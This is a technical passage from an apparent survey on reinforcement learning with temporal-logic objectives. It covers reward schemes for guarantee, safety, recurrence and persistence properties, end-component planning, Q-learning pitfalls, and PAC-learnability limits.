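This freedom removes the problem with F d. If a delivery has reward 1 and discount 0, and every other transition has reward 0 and discount 1, the utility is 0 before the first delivery and 1 from then on, however late it comes. For a safety requirement, a violation has reward −1 and discount 0. Any obligation property works too, if the agent's observations include the property's settling signal. The discount is then always 1, and the reward at each step is the change in the signal, starting from 0, so the rewards so far add up to the signal's current value. Alur and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it requires a fixed discount factor below 1.

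Rewards and discounts still cannot express GF b, even if they depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if its utility after n steps is at least as high for all large enough n. In an environment where the agent decides at every step whether b is true, all runs with infinitely many b's should rank equally, and above all others. Let cₙ be the utility after n steps of always choosing b. If the agent stops choosing b for good at any point, its utility must be below cₙ at infinitely many steps, since otherwise it would rank as high as always choosing b. The agent can therefore omit b until its utility is below cₙ, choose b once, and repeat this forever. The resulting run has infinitely many b's, but its utility is below cₙ infinitely often, so it ranks lower than always choosing b, which contradicts the requirement that the two rank equally.

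## Maximising each aggregation by planning and by learning

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can maximise each of the four aggregations exactly on the product process. A learner has to find a good policy from experience. Standard learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards, so each class needs a reward scheme whose expected sum equals or approaches the satisfaction probability.

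### One equation for guarantee and safety

Call a product state a *1-state* if the monitor outputs 1 there and a *0-state* otherwise. Let V(s) be the highest probability of satisfying F p from state s, and let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then V is 1 at every 1-state, and at every 0-state

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

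*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a gambler who starts with 5 units, wins or loses each bet with equal probability, and wants to reach 7. The best probability of reaching 7 from wealth x is V(x) = x/7, which is 5/7 at the start. This solves the equation, but so do other values. A gambler with nothing left cannot bet, so the equation for that state is only V(0) = V(0), which any number c satisfies. The other values are then V(x) = c + (1 − c)x/7. With c = 1, every state has value 1, including bankruptcy, from which the gambler cannot reach 7.

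The true V is the least non-negative solution of the equation. We can compute it by starting with V = 0 at all 0-states and applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, V(s) is the best probability of reaching a 1-state within n steps, which rises towards the best probability of ever reaching one. Every non-negative solution is at least as high as the starting values, and each round preserves this order, so no such solution is below the true V.

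For G p, V is 0 at every 0-state, and the same equation holds at the 1-states. The true V is now the greatest solution with no value above 1. We compute it by setting V to 1 at all 1-states and applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of avoiding 0-states for n steps, which falls towards the highest probability of avoiding them forever. If the robot is stuck in a safe corner, the equation there is again V = V, but the correct value is 1 for "never enter the stairwell" and 0 for "eventually deliver".

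For safety, any policy that always takes a maximising action is optimal. Under such a policy, V(s) is at most the probability of no violation within n steps, for every n, so it is at most the probability that no violation ever occurs. For guarantee, such a policy may not be optimal. A robot in the hall can go right and deliver, so V is 1 there, but waiting also has value 1 because the robot can still go right afterwards. If it always waits, it never delivers. The planner must therefore choose a maximising action that brings a 1-state closer. In their 2018 experiments, Hahn and colleagues broke such ties by choosing at random among all the best actions.

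### End components for recurrence and persistence

Whether a run satisfies GF p or FG p depends only on the states it visits infinitely often. With probability 1, these states and the actions taken infinitely often in them form an end component, a set in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. This is because, with probability 1, every possible outcome of an action taken infinitely often in some state also occurs infinitely often, so no such action can lead out of the set. Conversely, an agent inside an end component has a policy that stays there and visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, as *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) recalls.

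This reduces both classes to reaching a target:

- The best probability of GF p is the best probability of reaching an end component that contains a 1-state.
- The best probability of FG p is the best probability of reaching an end component that contains only 1-states.

For recurrence, the planner computes the *maximal* end components, which are those not contained in a larger one. It splits the process into parts whose states can all reach each other, removes every action that may leave its part, drops states without actions, and repeats until nothing changes. For persistence, it first deletes all 0-states and all actions that may lead to them. In both cases, the least solution of the value equation then gives the best way to reach the target. Once inside, a policy for GF p repeatedly takes a shortest path to a 1-state, and a policy for FG p takes any action that stays inside.

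In the corridor with p = (¬c) S d, the product has four states, which together form an end component. Two of them, (hall, 1) and (customer, 1), are 1-states, so the robot can satisfy GF p with probability 1. If the robot never goes left from the hall, these two states form an end component by themselves, so it can also satisfy FG p with probability 1.

### How a learner can settle on a false value

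*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)),

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The method is *model-free*, meaning that it never estimates the transition probabilities. To learn a satisfaction probability exactly we would like to set γ to 1, but then the equation's false solutions become a problem. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if all estimates start at 1, Q-learning without discounting can't lower any of them.

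Starting at 0 doesn't always help either. Suppose the robot can wait where it is or take a shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a pit. Let α be 0.5. After two successes, the estimate for the shortcut is 0.75. If the robot then waits twice, the estimate for waiting rises to 0.375 and then to 0.5625. Later failures lower the shortcut's estimate, which approaches 0.5 if the learning rate shrinks. But the estimate for waiting never falls, because waiting leads back to the same state, where the best estimate is at least the one for waiting, so the learner ends up preferring to wait forever.

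The waiting action causes the trouble because it forms an end component. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers Q-learning for reachability in processes without maximal end components.

### Reward schemes for guarantee, safety and recurrence

Three of the classes have simple schemes, all with undiscounted sums:

- **Guarantee:** at the first 1, give a reward of 1 and end the episode.
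- **Safety:** at the first 0, give a reward of −1 and end the episode.
- **Recurrence:** at each 1, end the episode with a small probability ε and a reward of 1. Otherwise continue without a reward.

For guarantee properties, the expected sum is the satisfaction probability, and for safety properties it is the satisfaction probability minus 1. A safe run never ends, so the learner has to cut it off. If it scores whole episodes and counts an unfinished one as safe, the score is too high. For example, a policy with a 0.1% chance of violation at each step is certain to fail eventually, but about 90% of its episodes survive 100 steps. Q-learning avoids this error if it keeps using the next state's estimated value at the cut-off.

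The recurrence scheme comes from Hahn and colleagues, who write ζ for 1 − ε. A run with infinitely many 1s ends with a reward with probability 1, however small ε is. A run with only k 1s does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most kε. For the options A, B and C from the section on the four aggregations, the expected rewards are:

| Option | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | Probability of GF p |
|---|---|---|---|
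| A: a 1 on every tenth transition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: always 1 or always 0, each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: twenty 1s, then only 0s | 0.878 | 0.182 | 0 |

Option A comes first in both columns. More generally, if some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, every ε is small enough, because only such a policy can earn the full reward of 1. If A is not available, the learner wrongly chooses C over B with ε = 0.1. It chooses B if ε is below about 0.034.

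Hahn and colleagues prove a general bound. Let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best, and let f be the largest expected number of 1s that a stationary deterministic policy collects before it enters its final set of states. Then any ε below δ/f works. For B and C the bound is 0.5/20 = 0.025, slightly stricter than necessary. Like the critical discount factor in the previous section, it depends on the unknown process.

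They tested the scheme with Q-learning on 21 small models, with 3 to 122 states, and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker. One model has two chains: the first consists of 1s but leads to a part of the model without any, while the second has no 1s but leads to a part with infinitely many. In theory any ε is small enough here, but with a large ε the learner gave both chains the same value and chose between them at random, which satisfied the requirement with probability 0.5. This probability jumped to 1 as ε fell. Large values of ε failed in practice because the chains' values were too close together. With ε = 0.5, a chain of twenty 1s has a value of 0.999999, which a learner can hardly distinguish from 1.

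A small ε delays the reward. On option A the expected wait is 10/ε steps, or 1,000 steps for ε = 0.01. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore give a reward of 1 whenever a 1 occurs, whether or not the episode ends there. The expected total is the old expected reward divided by ε, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (One sentence of their theorem has this division the wrong way round, but the formula below it is correct.) The episode does not have to end. The agent can instead receive 1 for the first 1, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on, so discounting happens only when it earns a reward.

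Bozkurt and colleagues discount at every step, but with two different factors. At a 1-state the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. At a 0-state there is no reward and the factor is γ, which is closer to 1. They prove that every policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability if both factors approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. The second condition ensures that long gaps between 1s cost almost nothing. The following values for A, B and C, with γ_B = 0.99, show why it matters:

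| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.5 | 0.182 |

The first row is the ordinary discounted sum, which favours B. In the second row A is barely ahead, and in the third A's value is close to 1. C's value doesn't depend on γ because its 1s all come first. It is 1 − γ_B²⁰ in every row, which approaches the satisfaction probability of 0 only as γ_B approaches 1.

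Bozkurt and colleagues used the factors in the third row for two grid worlds in which a robot slips sideways in one move out of five. In the first, the robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell without entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes on a product of 80 states, it had learned to avoid the shortest route, which carried a 20% risk, and to take one that was safe with probability 1. In the second, it had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to notify an adult whenever the baby woke. The automaton for this requirement has 47 states and the product has 940.

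If γ is 1, the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues is the same as discounting only at 1-states, apart from a constant factor. This removes one parameter and the error from long gaps, but the false solutions return. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example in which one action leads to a 1-state with value 1, and the other to a 0-state that loops forever. The equation for the loop is V = V, so V = 2 is a solution, which makes the wrong action look better. They prove that for a fixed policy the equation determines the value uniquely if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, the values in every final set of states without a 1-state must be fixed at 0, which requires finding those sets. Several published methods had set γ to 1 without discussing this.

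Requirements with several recurrence conditions allow more frequent rewards. The single past formula for GF a ∧ GF b gives a reward only when a b completes a pair. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) instead stores one bit for each condition. The agent receives a reward whenever it meets a condition whose bit is still 0, and the bits go back to 0 once it has met them all. With n conditions, this gives up to n rewards per round, in any order. However, the paper counts a policy as satisfying a formula if the satisfaction probability is above 0, which is much weaker than being optimal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more general product process with flexible rewards and discounting, designed to maximise the satisfaction probability.

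### Persistence and the moment of commitment

For FG p, a finite number of 0s must not lower the value of a run, but no prefix shows whether the last 0 has passed. One scheme mirrors the one for recurrence and ends the episode at each 0 with probability ε and a reward of −1. If we add 1 to the result, a run with k 0s has value (1 − ε)ᵏ, and a run with infinitely many has value 0. The expected value approaches the satisfaction probability as ε approaches 0. But with ε = 0.1, an option that gives twenty 0s and then 1s forever has a value of only 0.122, less than option B, although it is certain to satisfy FG p. With ε = 0.01 its value is 0.818. So for persistence, unlike recurrence, a large ε can make the learner prefer a worse policy even when some policy is certain to succeed.

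De Giacomo and colleagues turn persistence into recurrence, so that one kind of reward covers all four classes. A monitor that only reads labels can't do this, because FG p is not in general a recurrence property. They therefore give the agent an additional choice, the moment at which it commits to having seen the last 0. The construction uses two copies of the monitor:

1. Copy 0 contains all of the monitor's states. It works as usual, but none of its states counts as a success.
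2. Whenever the next label would take the monitor to a state with output 1, the agent may jump to that state in copy 1.
3. Copy 1 contains only the states with output 1, and all of them count as successes. If a label would make the output 0, the run falls into a trap, where it stays without any further success.

A trace satisfies FG p exactly when some choice of when to jump leads to infinitely many successes. For p = (¬c) S d, copy 0 has two states and copy 1 has one. The robot should make a delivery, jump to copy 1, and never return to the dock. If it recharges after the jump, the episode fails, even if the robot then makes another delivery and never returns to the dock again.

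Guessing the future like this can fail against an opponent who sees the guess. The opponent could produce only 1s until the agent commits, then a single 0, and then 1s forever. The trace satisfies FG p, but the run ends in the trap. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities don't depend on whether the agent has committed, so the agent can wait until it reaches an end component made up only of 1-states, commit there, and stay. By the planning result above, the best probability of doing so equals the best probability of satisfying FG p, so having to guess doesn't lower the best probability the agent can achieve. Automata with this property for every finite Markov decision process are called *good for MDPs*.

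De Giacomo and colleagues prove this with a game between two players. Spoiler runs a deterministic automaton for FG p, and Duplicator runs the automaton with two copies on the same labels. At some point, Spoiler must announce that an accepting end component has been reached and list everything that can still happen infinitely often. Duplicator stays in copy 0 until the announcement, then jumps to the other copy at the first opportunity.

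The result concerns the best policy, and a learner may still commit too early while exploring. Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the requirement FG x ∨ GF y and two equivalent automata. In the first, a long stretch of x without y can lead the agent to commit to FG x. The model had 108 decision points in two long chains, and the agent entered one at random. In one chain it saw x for a long time and then only y, and in the other the reverse. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with the second automaton reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1, while most policies learned with the first succeeded with probability 0.5.

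### Combining the four classes

De Giacomo and colleagues translate each part G p, F p, GF p or FG p of a formula into an automaton that must visit its accepting states infinitely often. They then combine the automata in pairs:

- For "or", both automata run side by side, and a step counts as accepting if either automaton is in an accepting state. The number of states is the product of the two sizes.
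- For "and", both also run side by side, and an additional bit records which one must accept next. The bit flips each time that automaton accepts, and a full round counts as one success. This doubles the number of states.

Negation turns each of the four forms into its dual, so it needs no separate construction. Both combinations preserve the good-for-MDPs property.

For "or", choosing one of the two automata at the start and running only that one takes fewer states, but it can lower the best probability of success because the right choice may depend on chance. In a two-by-two grid from Hahn and colleagues, the robot starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The action "go" moves the robot along its row with probability q and along its column otherwise, and "rest" leaves it where it is. The robot must stay in one of the two goals from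 some step on and never enter the forbidden cell. If it goes once and then rests, it succeeds with certainty. If it has to choose its goal in advance, it may land in the other one and can then leave only by risking the forbidden cell. Its best probability of success is then 1/(2 − q) for the goal in its starting row and 1/(1 + q) for the goal in its starting column. For q = 0.5, both are 2/3.

For a PPLTL+ formula of length n, the final automaton has at most 2^O(n) states, the best possible bound. For LTLf+, whose inner formulas look forwards, the bound is doubly exponential. A formula with 42 persistence parts could give the agent 2⁴² ways to commit at a single step, about four trillion. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent decide about only one part at a time, which leaves two choices per step but multiplies the number of states by 42. These results are proved but not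 tested experimentally, and an implementation in tools such as the model checker PRISM was still planned when the paper appeared.

### Learners that replace the sum

Another approach starts from the aggregation itself. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, take any function f of the rewards in a finite episode and convert it into an ordinary sum. The new reward at each step is the change in f since the previous step, so the rewards add up to the final value of f. To compute the change, the state must include a summary h of the rewards so far. For the maximum and minimum, h is the largest or smallest reward so far, and the new rewards after the first step are

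max(0, r − h) for the maximum, and min(0, r − h) for the minimum.

For a 0/1 signal, h is the latched value of O p or H p. The maximum then gives a reward of 1 at the first 1, as in the scheme for guarantee, and the minimum gives a reward of −1 at the first 0, as in the scheme for safety. The approach covers only these two of the four aggregations. The other two are limits, which do not depend on any finite beginning of a run, so they have no running value whose changes could serve as rewards.

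An earlier method by Cui and Yu (2023) has no such summary. They replace the sum inside the learning update with another operation, for example to maximise the smallest bandwidth along a path through a network. According to Nägele and colleagues, the method works only with Q-learning, in deterministic environments, and for a narrower class of functions. A small calculation shows why chance matters. Suppose the current reward is 0.5 and the next is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected maximum is 0.75, but the maximum of 0.5 and the expected next reward is only 0.5. For 0/1 signals this error disappears. A current reward of 1 already settles the maximum, and a current reward of 0 leaves it to the future, so

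V(s) = max(r(s), maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′))

is simply the value equation for guarantee. With the minimum in place of the outer maximum, it is the one for safety.

Nägele and colleagues report that their method did slightly better than Cui and Yu's even in the restricted setting. They also trained a simulated lunar lander with a penalty for its highest speed during the flight. Over five training runs per setting, it consistently balanced landing well and staying slow better than a lander penalised for its squared speed at every step. In a test with stock market data from 2006 to 2021, the objective was the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation. Maximising it exactly gave a ratio of 13.33 on the training years, against 10.51 for the usual approximation. On the final test years the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53, which is no real difference. Nägele and colleagues attribute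 this to overfitting.

### What a learner cannot guarantee

All these schemes have a parameter that must be small enough, or need enough experience to find the rare transitions that matter. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this dependence. They use the standard of *PAC learning* (probably approximately correct), which requires that, for any chosen ε and δ and in every environment, the learner returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds.

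The proof uses the two processes from the previous section, in which each attempt leaves the start state with probability p and the actions for goal and trap swap roles. A learner that has seen no such move chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them. The probability of seeing none in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The failure probability is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2 in one of the processes, and keeping it down to δ requires

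N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p = 0.01 and about 16,100 if p = 0.0001. The numbers of states and actions stay the same, so no polynomial in them is large enough for every p. The bound holds even if the learner has a simulator and can sample any action in any state.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to other formulas by looking for traces whose outcome could still change after any number of steps. A robot that delivers at every step satisfies GF d, but after any number of deliveries it could still stop for good and violate the formula. If the start state is labelled d, one exit leads to deliveries forever and the other leads to none, then learning to satisfy GF d is the same problem as learning to reach the first exit. Every formula outside the guarantee class has a satisfying trace of this kind, and every formula outside the safety class has a violating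 trace for which, after any number of steps, some continuation would still satisfy the formula. A formula that is not finitary is outside at least one of these classes, so the bound applies to it.

Yang and colleagues found in experiments that several algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, needed more samples as the transition probabilities became less favourable. For the two-exit process, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell how high that chance is after a given number of samples.

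There are several ways around the theorem, and each gives up part of the standard:

- **A deadline.** "A delivery within 100 steps" is finitary, so it is learnable, but it is a different requirement from F d.
- **Knowledge of the environment.** Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If 459 attempts at an action never produce some outcome, the learner can rule it out with 99% confidence, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. It can then work out which end components exist.
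- **A best-effort bound.** Ashok and colleagues (2019) let the learner run for a given time and return a policy together with an error bound. In the worst case the bound is 1, which says nothing.
- **A softer objective.** With ε or the discount factors fixed in advance, the reward schemes above define objectives of their own. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these are learnable, but the best policy for them may not be the best for the original formula.

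Recent work mostly follows the second route or weakens the guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues list the quantities that PAC guarantees have relied on so far: the smallest transition probability, the mixing time (how quickly a process approaches its long-run behaviour) and an expected distance to the target. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses such a distance for games in which players take turns. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) aims for near-optimal policies for recurrence under a constraint, and leaves multiple constraints and general omega-regular requirements to future work.

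Palasamudram and colleagues do not assume that any of these quantities is known. In each stage, their algorithm for reachability refines its estimates of the unknown quantities, builds a partial model from simulated runs, and computes a policy from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities. It uses *bounded value iteration*, which approaches the value from both below and above. They prove that the learned policies become optimal in the limit. The method extends to LTL requirements because these reduce to reachability. This result is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because the number of samples has no fixed limit, so the user cannot know in advance when the policy will be good enough.
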